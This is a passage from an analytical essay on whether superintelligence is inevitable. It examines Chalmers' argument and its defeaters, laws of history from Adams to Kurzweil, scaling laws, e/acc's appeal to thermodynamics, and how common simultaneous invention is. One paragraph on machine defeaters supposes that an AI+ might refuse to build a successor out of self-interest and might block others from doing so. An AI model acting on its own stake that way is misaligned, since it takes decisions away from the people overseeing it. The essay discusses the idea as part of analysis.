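If each generation improves on the last by 10%, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase, so Chalmers does not need the thesis to hold for ever. In the bottom row there is no explosion. Drew McDermott, one of the 2012 commentators, objected that shrinking steps reach a limit. Chalmers replied that the induction already assumes a minimum step, so a critic has to show that this assumption is false, not just that it could be.

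Chalmers' evidence for the thesis is slight. He says that 10% increases would probably lead to breakthroughs, and that even among humans, a relatively small advantage in design ability let Alan Turing design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, has two objections to this example. It comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence that gains continue. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but could not have designed what he did. Toby Walsh, quoted in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), similarly objected that being good at a task is different from being good at improving your ability to do it.

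Chalmers heard a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a "superteacher" who surpassed every existing teacher could train even better ones, leading to a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects this, presumably because pupils' brains have limits and a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Chalmers thinks AI may differ from teaching in these respects, but the parody shows that the ability to produce better successors is not enough to guarantee an explosion.

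### Whether the gains shrink

Thorstad gives more general reasons to expect the gains to shrink. Researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Thorstad argues that the problems get harder no matter who works on them, so AI researchers would face the same difficulty. A single bottleneck can also limit the speed of a whole process. If nine-tenths of a process became instantaneous and the rest stayed the same, the whole would be only ten times faster. And in chess, Go and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear improvements in performance. Thorstad says that none of this makes an intelligence explosion physically impossible, but he thinks its defenders have not met their burden of proof.

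Researchers have since made some measurements. Chan and colleagues describe a quantity, r, that compares the growth of an automated research workforce with the rate at which progress gets harder. Progress fades if r is below 1 and speeds up for as long as r stays above 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, based on historical data from three subfields of AI, are between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed it, AI progress would become ten times faster than today within about eighteen months.

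These estimates go against Thorstad, but the data are limited and the conditions are demanding. Experiments may need more and more chips, training runs can take three months or longer, and some tasks may resist automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this last limit. The slower of two processes sets the pace: the growth in effective computing power as software improves, and the rate at which tasks that only humans can do stop holding research back. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) leaves open whether improvements compound over many generations, since gains over a few do not imply sustained acceleration.

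AI is taking over more of the work. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's figures, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. They judge that the productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but were probably approaching it.

The time between generations matters as much as the size of the gains. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, discusses an old model by Ray Solomonoff in which each generation of machines doubles computing speed and so halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and so on, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord proves that speed can become infinite in a finite time only if the time per generation shrinks towards zero fast enough, which any minimum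 time prevents. With a minimum of three months per generation, speed in Solomonoff's model would stay finite but eventually grow sixteenfold every year.

So an explosion in the mathematical sense is less likely than some models imply, but Chalmers' conclusion does not require one. Growth of 2% a year is not explosive, yet by Thorstad's own arithmetic it would multiply intelligence a thousandfold in about 350 years. A ceiling below superintelligence would refute the third premise. Kaplan argues that self-improvement always ends in a steady state, using the example of a browser that cuts the time it takes to fetch a page from ten seconds to one, then to a tenth of a second, but can never fetch the page before you ask for it. This is true, but the browser still becomes a hundred times faster along the way.

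Even a ceiling on AI ability near the human level might not do much to prevent superintelligence. Chalmers asks what we should call a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one frontier developer's existing chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Bostrom might not count such a workforce as a single intellect, but it could keep looking for ways to build a superintelligent one.

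In 2012 Chalmers wrote that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he regretted that no commentator had focused on it. He had no conclusive argument that AI++ is possible. On present evidence the third premise is the least certain of the three, but the objections to it are better reasons to doubt that AI++ will follow quickly than to think it will never come.

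### Defeaters

If all three premises are true, people and their machines have, or will have, the capacity to create superintelligence, and the question is whether they will use it. Chalmers assumes that anyone who can do something will do it if they want to enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable. He therefore divides defeaters, the things that could keep the capacity from being used, into lack of motivation and unfavourable circumstances.

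Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as disasters and resource shortages. A world war or an accident with self-replicating nanotechnology could end technological progress before anyone reaches AI or AI+. Most feedback loops in nature run down because they exhaust some resource, and an intelligence explosion might do so too. Chalmers thinks foreseeable energy supplies would probably last for many generations of AI+, which might also find new supplies. He admits that the boundary between a situational defeater and a lack of capacity is blurred here, because a severe enough shortage could mean that the capacity never existed.

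Motivational defeaters are of two sorts. As superintelligence gets closer, most people may not want to create it (disinclination), or some people may stop others by legal, financial or military means (active prevention). Chalmers evidently counts prevention as motivational because he is thinking of humanity as a whole, which in such a case is able to go on but has a strong enough motive not to. A company that the police have shut down may be as keen as ever to continue, so from its point of view the police are an unfavourable circumstance.

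Machines can supply defeaters too. An AI+ might decline to build a successor because its designers designed it to, or because it worked out that a successor would not be in its interests. It might also stop others from building one. A believer in the explosion could answer that one AI+ that badly wants a more intelligent successor would be enough. Chalmers thinks this may be right if that AI+ is the first, but that if others already exist, they may be able to control it.

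Chalmers, whose argument for superintelligence is the best known, gives no probabilities but does rank the obstacles. He considers defeaters more serious than the possibility that intelligence fails to amplify itself or that it brings no other useful abilities, and he thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. So in his view, if superintelligence fails to arrive, the most likely reason is that somebody decided against it. He also says it is "far from obvious" that there will be any defeaters, and doubts that active prevention could succeed indefinitely.

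Chalmers was, if anything, more doubtful about prevention in his 2012 reply. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed an "AI Nanny", an AI+ that would stop people from building further AI+ until they understood the risks better. Chalmers objected that a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary system of the same intelligence, so by the time it was ready, someone would already have an ordinary system one level above it. Enormous coordination might solve this, but a single breakaway project could ruin the effort. When Jesse Prinz suggested that humanity might destroy itself first, Chalmers answered "Perhaps so, perhaps not" and settled for the limited conclusion that superintelligence will come if there are no defeaters.

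### A conditional conclusion

That limited conclusion is conditional, so it leaves open whether there will be a defeater. Suppose someone is 90% confident that AI++ will come if there are no defeaters, and thinks there is a 50% chance of a defeater. The chance that AI++ arrives without a defeater is then 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. For someone with the same 90% confidence who gives a defeater only a 5% chance, it is about 86%. Both people can fully accept Chalmers' argument, which supports the 90% figure. They disagree about how likely it is that wars, shortages or human decisions will prevent AI++.

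If the conditional is true, nobody can rely on the technology to stall by itself at a safe level. A temporary defeater, like the thirty-year limit in the hazard-rate example, would then only delay superintelligence. Survivors of a nuclear war might rebuild their industry within a century or two, and a parliament can quickly repeal a ban.

But the argument counts deliberate prevention as a possible defeater, so it does not show that superintelligence is inevitable whatever people choose. Getting from Chalmers' conclusion to Amodei's "probably inevitable" requires the further premise that no defeater will occur, or at least none that lasts. Chalmers does not think facts about AI itself can establish this premise, so support for it would have to come from elsewhere, such as a law of history or the pressure of competition.

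## Claims that a law of nature or history leads to superintelligence

A law of history could supply the premise that Chalmers' argument leaves open. If technology had to keep advancing whatever people decided, a war or a ban might delay superintelligence but could not prevent it. Since 1904, several writers have claimed to find such a law or have borrowed one from physics. Their claims are versions of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that human choices have little effect on it.

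### What philosophers ask of a law

According to Reutlinger, Schurz and colleagues (2024), philosophers traditionally expected a physical law to be a true, universal statement that supports counterfactual claims, which are claims about what would happen if something were different. Two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* show why truth and universality are not enough. Presumably, no sphere of gold anywhere is more than a mile across, and no sphere of uranium is either. But physics would allow someone with enough gold to make such a sphere, whereas uranium has a critical mass, beyond which a chain reaction would blow the sphere apart. Only the uranium statement therefore supports a claim about what would happen if somebody tried. Maudlin, in *A Modest Proposal*, describes it as widely noted that laws, unlike accidental regularities, support counterfactual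 claims.

A law can also have conditions. Galileo's law that falling bodies accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared holds only on Earth, and laws in biology or psychology usually hold only if nothing else interferes. Some useful regularities are not laws. The encyclopedia entry *Laws, Scientific* gives the example of a car whose top speed on a flat, dry road depends on the position of the accelerator pedal. You can use this relationship to work out how fast the car would have gone if the driver had pressed harder, but not how fast it would have gone with a different engine or whether the driver will press the pedal.

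A law of nature or history could make superintelligence inevitable only if the law held even if people tried to prevent superintelligence.

### Adams' coal and Kurzweil's computers

The American historian Henry Adams proposed an early law of this kind in *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904. He measured progress by world coal output, which had roughly doubled every ten years from 1840 to 1900. The power of steamships seemed to follow the same rule. Starting from 30,000 horsepower in 1905 and halving it for each earlier decade, he got 234 horsepower for 1835, which he considered accurate enough. Adams concluded that a law "definite and constant as any law of mechanics" would hold regardless of human convenience, and that at this rate every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. Fisher and Severini report that he later extended the law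 to thought itself and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Adams knew his evidence was thin. He had no statistics from before 1820, so he suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century and remarked that theory "may assume what it likes". He also allowed that if the mind behaved like a vegetable, it would reach its limits of growth. Coal output soon fell below his curve. Twelve more doublings by 2020 would have multiplied the output of 1900 by about 4,000, but it actually rose roughly tenfold.

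*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) had better data. Kurzweil's law covers every evolutionary process, biological or technological. The methods that one stage produces help to create the next, so progress speeds up. As the process becomes more cost-effective, "greater resources are deployed", which speeds it up further. Each method eventually exhausts its potential, and a new one takes over. Kurzweil's main evidence is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Five successive technologies kept this going, from the mechanical calculators of the 1890 census to integrated circuits.

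*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes the law as a supposed proof that the Singularity is inevitable. It gives Kurzweil's dates of 2029 for AI that can do everything a human can and 2045 for a billionfold increase in human intelligence through merging with AI.

The trend in computing is real, but Kurzweil's law extends far beyond it. Airliners are no faster than they were in the 1960s. Bacteria have been evolving for billions of years without any obvious acceleration, and his biological milestones, from the first cells to *Homo sapiens*, are only the ones that led to us. His claim that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade can't be checked because there is no unit for measuring it.

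Even in computing, two steps in Kurzweil's argument depend on human choice or luck. Investors usually put more money into a technology that is getting cheaper and better, but they could choose not to. And when one computing method reaches its limits, nothing guarantees that there is another to find. Computing has moved to a new method four times, which is a reason to expect a fifth move but doesn't prove that one will happen.

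Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks Kurzweil mistook S-curves for exponentials. An S-curve rises steeply and then levels off at a ceiling. Its growth rate is proportional to the room left below the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, it still grows at 99% of the exponential rate, so the two are hard to tell apart in early data. Kurzweil answered that he and Modis disagree only about when the curves will flatten. But S-curves are not laws of history either. Fisher and Severini recount that Modis fitted one to internet use in the early 2000s and expected use to settle at around 72%. In the United States it has reached about 92% and is still rising.

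Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 looks much less outlandish now than it did in 2001, and it may yet prove right. That would make him a good forecaster, but it would not show that AI would have arrived on time even if people had tried to stop it.

### Moore's law as an industry target

The best-known trend in Kurzweil's plot is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in the 1970s that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every two years. Kurzweil expected this to end by 2019, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide. He doubts an explanation from Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who called Moore's law "a set of industry expectations and goals".

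Isaac's explanation fits what the industry did. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, new chemicals and new design software, mostly from different companies, and having one of these ready years before the others is of little use. From the 1990s until 2016 the industry therefore published roadmaps, which set out what each kind of supplier would have to achieve, and by when, to keep the doubling going. Each company also had reason to keep up because it expected its rivals to. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the standard example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Moore's law was also partly self-fulfilling, though with a productive result.

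The doubling also took more and more work. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that keeping it up took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. By the paper's measure, a workforce of the original size would by then have needed about 36 years for each doubling. Physics made the doubling possible, but it stayed on schedule because companies kept paying for more research, and the trend would have broken if they had stopped expanding that research.

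Fisher and Severini think AGI could become inevitable in a similar way, largely because enough powerful competitors believe it is. It would then stay inevitable only as long as they kept believing this.

### Scaling laws

Scaling laws are closer to real laws. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and found that one formula fitted the results well:

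L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next fragment of text, so lower is better.
- N is the number of parameters in the model.
- D is the number of text fragments in its training data.
- E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited N and D, because nobody can fully predict what people will write.
- A and B set the size of the penalties for having a small model and for having little data.
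- a and b set how quickly those penalties shrink as N and D grow.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments of text, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.07 + 0.09, or about 1.86. Making both numbers ten times larger takes a hundred times as much compute and lowers the loss to about 1.77. That halves the part of the loss above the floor E, and halving it again takes roughly another hundredfold increase in compute.

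The formula describes only one way of building and training models. Its constants are estimates, and when Besiroglu and three colleagues re-analysed the data in 2024, they put b at about 0.37. A lower loss is also not the same as intelligence. Still, the formula does support "what if" claims, since it predicts how well a model would have done with twice the data.

But the formula only describes how performance depends on the inputs N and D. It doesn't predict whether anyone will supply them. It would predict slower progress if developers had fewer chips, and it would still hold if every developer closed tomorrow.

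The supply of computing power depends on how much developers and their investors are willing to spend and how many chips factories can make. It could grow faster, stall or shrink without any change in the laws of physics.

### The appeal to thermodynamics

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes effective accelerationism, or e/acc, as a set of ideas popular in Silicon Valley that promotes fast, unconstrained technological development as the way to solve global problems. According to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, e/acc supporters claim that the second law of thermodynamics makes AGI inevitable. The law itself is as well established as any in science. In an isolated system, entropy, roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless, does not decrease. Living things keep themselves orderly by releasing heat and waste, which increases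 the entropy around them.

The argument needs something beyond the second law. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the pseudonymous Beff Jezos relies on "dissipative adaptation", an idea from the physicist Jeremy England. It starts from a known result about processes that release heat into surroundings at a constant temperature:

(chance of the process) / (chance of its exact reverse) = e^(Q/kT)

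Here Q is the heat released, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. When a billiard ball rolls to a stop, friction warms the cloth slightly. For the reverse to happen, the atoms of the cloth would have to push the ball back into motion together. For an ordinary shot, the ratio has more than 10^19 digits.

England used this result to compare the states a system might end up in. If an outside source such as sunlight keeps driving the system, then, other things being equal, it is more likely to end up in a state that it reached by absorbing more energy from the source and releasing it as heat. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014) argues that driven matter should therefore come to look adapted to whatever drives it, even if nothing in it can reproduce. Jezos concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures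 more energy. He argues that intelligence is good at capturing energy, so physics is pushing towards smarter civilisations.

The physicists themselves are more cautious. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, says dissipative adaptation is still somewhat controversial because its link to actual physical systems is unclear. He cites a simulation by England and two colleagues in which a simple imaginary chemistry ended up in states that were less able to absorb energy than earlier ones. England wrote in 2015 that the most likely outcome is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet".

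Other things are also rarely equal. The outcome depends on the internal energy of each state and on how easily each change can reverse, and nobody can calculate these for anything as complicated as a planet. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a tree. Sunlight turns into heat whether it falls on leaves or on bare soil, so dissipation gives the tree no clear advantage over the soil. Mercury takes in and releases roughly as much solar energy as Earth but has no life.

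The argument fails completely for the universe as a whole, because England's result requires an outside source of energy and, as far as anyone knows, there is nothing outside the universe. If physics did favour whatever produces the most entropy, it would favour black holes. By the essay's calculation, dropping nutrients into a black hole the size of a collapsed star produces far more entropy than feeding them to bacteria could. Nothing in the equation refers to intelligence, so a result that favoured brains over soil would have to come from the biology.

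E/acc's own programme is also hard to reconcile with inevitability. Jezos urges people to accelerate the process and warns that over-regulation slows it down. By contrast, as the LessWrong essay points out, someone who falls out of an aeroplane cannot choose whether to obey gravity. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) has the same difficulty. It calls the growth of complex systems an innate physical imperative, but describes four possible futures for civilisation, including one in which society fails to make use of AI and another in which it uses strict regulation or economic limits to hold back the growth of computing. The paper raises the concern that waste heat from unlimited computing could overheat the planet, so in its account physics gives people a reason to restrain computing.

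### Dick's intelligence principle and Sutton's four steps

A law about societies would be a better candidate. Dick (2003), a historian of astronomy, proposes an "Intelligence Principle" in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*. It holds that improving knowledge and intelligence is the main driving force of cultural evolution. He adds that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". Bostrom's technological completion conjecture makes a similar claim about all important capabilities, provided development does not effectively stop. Dick infers from his principle that a civilisation which lasts more than a thousand years after inventing computers will almost certainly have become one of machines.

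Dick bases the principle on selection. He argues that a society that can increase its intelligence will do so, or will "fail to do so at its own peril", because more intelligent rivals will outcompete it. A society could still refuse and suffer for it later, so the principle describes a pressure, which would be weak if there were no rivals or if all of them refused together. Dick also admits that there is no widely accepted theory of how cultures evolve, and that without one he is extrapolating from current trends. So the principle is not well established as a general law, and the conditions under which it would hold are unclear.

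Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks that digital intelligence or augmented humans will inevitably succeed humanity. He gives four reasons in Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, and his argument directly addresses human coordination.

| Sutton's step | What depends on nature | What depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| No government or organisation dominates the world, and there is no consensus on how to run it | Nothing | Whether they can agree, if only about AI |
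| Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works | Whether it is within their grasp | Whether they go on looking, and others let them |
| They will go past the human level to superintelligence | Whether higher levels are possible | Whether anyone builds such a system |
| The most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time | Whether intelligence gives that much advantage | How much control people hand over |

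Sutton's fourth step concerns what happens after superintelligence exists, so only the first three support the claim that it will arrive. The second and third are much the same as Chalmers' premises. But Chalmers made an exception for defeaters, and Sutton's first step is meant to rule out the most important one, a joint decision not to proceed.

That step is true of the present, but this doesn't show that it will stay true, or that preventing superintelligence would take a consensus about how to run the world. The American and Soviet governments both supported the smallpox campaign while disagreeing about most other things. Agreement on AI may be much harder because the gains from cheating would be larger, but that is a political claim that needs political evidence.

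In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, Sutton calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe". He is more careful about his best-known generalisation, the "bitter lesson" that AI methods which use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Developers often cite it as a reason to build larger models. In the interview, Sutton called it an empirical observation about one 70-year period, which need not hold for the next 70 years.

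### The test from the sky

If a law of nature or of cultural evolution leads to superintelligence, it should apply on other planets too. Dick estimates that intelligence could have appeared in our galaxy four to five billion years ago. The physicist Frank Tipler and others have argued that a civilisation with space travel could spread across the galaxy in a few million years, about a thousandth of the time available. If every civilisation built a superintelligence that expanded, we might expect to see probes, signals or huge engineering works. Astronomers have found none. This mismatch is a version of the Fermi paradox.

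One possible answer is that no other civilisations exist nearby, perhaps because life or intelligence rarely begins. That is compatible with every civilisation building superintelligence. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil takes this view and concludes that humanity is probably "in the lead".

Superintelligent machines might also exist without our noticing. Dick points out that they would not need to be near a star like the Sun, or on a planet at all, and might have little interest in sending messages to creatures like us. Searches have also covered only a small share of the possible radio signals. In 2018 the astronomer Jason Wright and two colleagues compared that share to a hot tub or small swimming pool of water out of all the Earth's oceans.

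There is also a selection effect. If an expanding superintelligence had reached Earth a hundred million years ago and used it for materials, humans would not have evolved to look for it. Anyone able to look lives somewhere that no such machine has taken over, so we should partly expect to see none nearby, whether or not they are common elsewhere.

The strength of the evidence therefore depends on a person's other beliefs. Suppose someone gives even odds to the view that every civilisation builds an expanding superintelligence and the view that hardly any does. Suppose also that the chance of a quiet sky is 95% on the second view. If they think other civilisations may well be absent or hard to see, they might put the chance of a quiet sky on the first view at 60%, and the silence then lowers their confidence in that view from 50% to 39%. If they are sure that civilisations are common and expansion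 is conspicuous, they might put that chance at 5%, and their confidence drops to 5%. The silence is thus stronger evidence against the claim in Centauri Dreams' *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), which calls postbiological life inevitable on all Earthlike planets and presumes that such planets are everywhere, than against Kurzweil's.

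## The claim that whatever can be invented will be invented

A less ambitious argument for inevitability rests on the history of invention. Inventors working separately have often invented the same device within a few years of one another, and sometimes within hours, so the device would apparently have been invented without any one of them. Some writers conclude that people will eventually invent everything that is both possible and important, including superintelligence.

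### Bostrom's conjecture

Bostrom's version, which he calls the technological completion conjecture, is that if efforts at scientific and technological development "do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He counts a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

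He compares all the basic capabilities that technology could provide to a large box, and research to sand poured into it. The way you pour the sand decides where it piles up first, but if you keep pouring, it eventually fills the box. Funding can bring one capability forward and delay another. The delayed one still arrives, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding have made the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Superintelligence might follow this pattern. With cheaper chips and better algorithms, a university could one day afford a training run that only a frontier developer can afford today.

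The conjecture's condition concerns science and technology as a whole, so a world that banned AI research but carried on with physics, medicine and chip design would still satisfy it. If superintelligence is possible and important, a permanent ban would therefore refute the conjecture. The conjecture makes no prediction about a world where the condition is false, but that would take something far more drastic, such as a very stable political system that used surveillance and population control to keep everything as it was. Bostrom discusses such a system as one way in which civilisation might stop developing.

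Bostrom says that the conjecture could be false in two ways. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to reach. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research in general continues. Permanently preventing superintelligence would be an example of the second. The box of sand analogy makes such cases look unlikely, but it leaves out deliberate prevention, and a tiny research effort is enough only if nobody stops it.

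Bostrom does not define "basic capability" when he states the conjecture. He presumably means a broad ability, such as crossing an ocean by air, and not a particular machine, such as Concorde. What the conjecture implies about superintelligence depends on which capability is meant. If it is solving scientific problems that defeat the best humans, a collection of specialised systems might provide it, and the conjecture could hold without anyone building a superintelligence. Achieving intelligence far beyond the human level in almost every field, however, would require a superintelligence.

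### Whether superintelligence could go unused

Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not imply using it in any particular way, or at all. He also defines technology as useful information that people can pass on. By this definition, the knowledge of how to make tractors is technology, while a tractor is only an artefact. Humanity could therefore have the technology for superintelligence and never build it.

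Some technologies have gone unbuilt even though people knew how to build them. Nielsen (2026) recalls in *Which Future?* that in 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard proposed hydrogen bombs salted with cobalt, and projected that a small number could make the world uninhabitable. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one.

With AI, it is harder to separate knowing how to build something from building it. Nobody can be sure that a training method produces superintelligence until somebody has trained a system with it, and the developer is already using the system during reinforcement learning and testing. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies are now rushing to move their own systems to newer encryption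 by the first half of 2027.

After testing a superintelligence, a developer could store its parameters on a disk and never run it again. The capability would stay unused only as long as everyone with access to the disk kept choosing to leave it alone. Prevention, in the sense of stopping anyone from building a superintelligence, would already have failed.

### The tech tree

Barnett and colleagues make a much stronger claim than Bostrom does. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in much the same order, whatever anyone chooses now. They compare technology to the "tech tree" in strategy games, in which each invention unlocks others, and say that people discover this tree rather than design it. They wrote their essay for Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, and it ends with an advertisement for software engineers.

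The argument for this claim begins with the fact that some inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could invent the telescope before people learned to grind lenses, or electric lighting before they learned to generate electricity. This shows only that some inventions must come before others, not that people will build something once it becomes possible.

Barnett and colleagues cite simultaneous inventions as evidence that inventions also follow once they are possible. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately found the same way of smelting aluminium, by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's telephone application was the US patent office's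 fifth filing of the day, and a similar document from Elisha Gray was its thirty-ninth. For AI, they estimate from Nvidia's revenue that there were enough chips to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 from about 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

The remaining evidence comes from societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the peoples of the Americas had developed separately from Europe's for more than 10,000 years. Yet the Aztecs, like the Spanish, had irrigation, currency, the concept of zero, cities on rectangular grids, a hereditary nobility and officials who collected taxes. Barnett and colleagues infer that the problems societies face often have only one efficient solution.

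The same comparison also shows differences. The Spanish arrived with steel, gunpowder and ocean-going ships, none of which the Aztecs had. In *Technocalvinism*, a point-by-point reply to the Mechanize essay, Luke Drago adds that Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but never on carts. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals. Drago objects that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals.

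More recent separations provide a better test, because there are records of what each side knew. The economist Matt Clancy describes two in *How common is independent discovery?*, a review published on New Things Under the Sun. During the First World War, scientists on opposite sides largely stopped reading each other's work, and the share of their citations that went to enemy papers fell by 85%. The topics of their papers grew further apart each year until the war ended. In the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole subfields that Americans had barely touched. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for 20 years on a problem that nobody in the United States could help with, and then learned that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on similar problems.

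So separated groups that start with much the same knowledge can come to study different things within a few years. But neither side in the Cold War lacked anything as basic as calculus or computers.

### How common simultaneous invention is

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that several people had made independently. Kelly (2009) writes in *Progression of the Inevitable* that the list runs from 1420 to 1901 and includes five claimants to the steamboat and six to the electric railway. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had 261 examples. Merton noticed that scholars had been independently rediscovering this pattern since at least the early nineteenth century, and he thought that discoveries made by only one person were the ones that needed explaining.

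Such lists show that simultaneous invention happens, but not how often, because their compilers were looking for examples. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) instead used a general list, Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, and examined about 190 inventions from between 1800 and 1970. For 105 of them, or 55%, more than one person had made a plausible effort. That includes people who only described a mechanism that might have worked, such as Julius Lilienfeld, who in 1926 filed a patent for a kind of transistor that nobody could have built with the materials of the time. In 72 cases, or 38%, more than one effort succeeded or came close. The rate hardly varied between decades or between kinds of invention.

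Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, gives an even higher figure. He cites surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, which found that two or more teams had invented almost every one at nearly the same time. The exceptions often came from accidents or experimental mistakes.

The figures are far lower for ordinary research. In a 1966 survey of academics, 1.2% said that somebody had beaten them to the result they were working on. If the average project was half finished, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. A later study of structural biology, where researchers file nearly every finished protein model in a shared database, found that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office decided only 1,329 disputes over who invented something first, compared with some 6.3 million successful applications, or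 about 0.02%.

Clancy calculates that if somebody abandons an idea, and the chance that someone else publishes it is 2 to 3% each year, the chance that anyone does so within twenty years is only 33 to 46%. But important ideas attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in the structural biology data had almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical one. If the annual chance for an important idea is 10%, the chance that somebody finds it within twenty years is 88%. Clancy concludes that the central ideas in human knowledge would probably be found even if some researchers abandoned them, while minor ones might not be, and that the discoveries most likely to be lost are those whose importance nobody sees in advance.

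Superintelligence is at the opposite extreme. Good described its importance in 1965, and companies now spend enormous sums trying to build it. On these figures, if it is possible, another team would probably take over if one gave up.

### The inventions missing from the lists

Whether inventors worked independently is harder to establish than a list of simultaneous inventions suggests. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both vulcanised rubber, but Potter notes that Hancock apparently began only after examining a sample of Goodyear's. Even the independence of Bell's and Gray's work on the telephone is in doubt. One biographer of Bell thinks Gray had heard rumours of Bell's plans, while according to the website Heleo a former patent clerk admitted taking $100 to reveal Gray's drawings.

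A more serious problem is selection. Potter's source lists inventions that changed history, so it cannot include anything that nobody invented. A simple model gives an idea of how much might be missing. Kelly reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton combined several lists into 1,546 cases and counted how many discoveries had two finders, how many had three, and so on. The counts followed a Poisson distribution, which is what chance produces when many people each have a small probability of success. If a discovery has m independent finders on average, then

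share of discoveries with exactly k finders = m^k × e^(−m) / k!

The formula also covers k = 0, the discoveries that nobody makes, whose share is e^(−m).

| Average number of finders (m) | Nobody finds it | One finder | Two or more | Share of known discoveries with two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 37% | 23% | 38% |
| 1.4 | 25% | 35% | 41% | 54% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

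Potter's 38% corresponds to an average of about 0.9 finders, and the 55% to about 1.4. If the model were right, between a quarter and two-fifths of comparable inventions would have had no inventor in that period. The true share is probably lower. Many people drop a project when they hear that a rival has finished, as the mathematician Jacques Hadamard recorded doing, so those near-duplicates don't appear on lists. Inventions also differ in how many people want them. Still, the table shows that simultaneous invention can be common while many possible inventions go unmade.

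Other inventions arrived very late. Drago points out that the Greeks had a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and that nobody made anything similarly complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. The Montgolfier brothers' hot-air balloon of 1783 was cloth and paper over a fire, and Europeans could have built one centuries earlier.

Barnett and colleagues could answer that all these inventions did arrive in the end. Drago calls this unfalsifiable, since a believer can always say that an invention needs more time. That is a fair criticism of the claim that every invention arrives eventually, and delays of centuries count against the claim that inventions follow soon after they become possible. But most of these examples come from times when few people worked on inventions and news travelled slowly, so they are weak evidence that a technology thousands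 of well-paid researchers are pursuing would take centuries.

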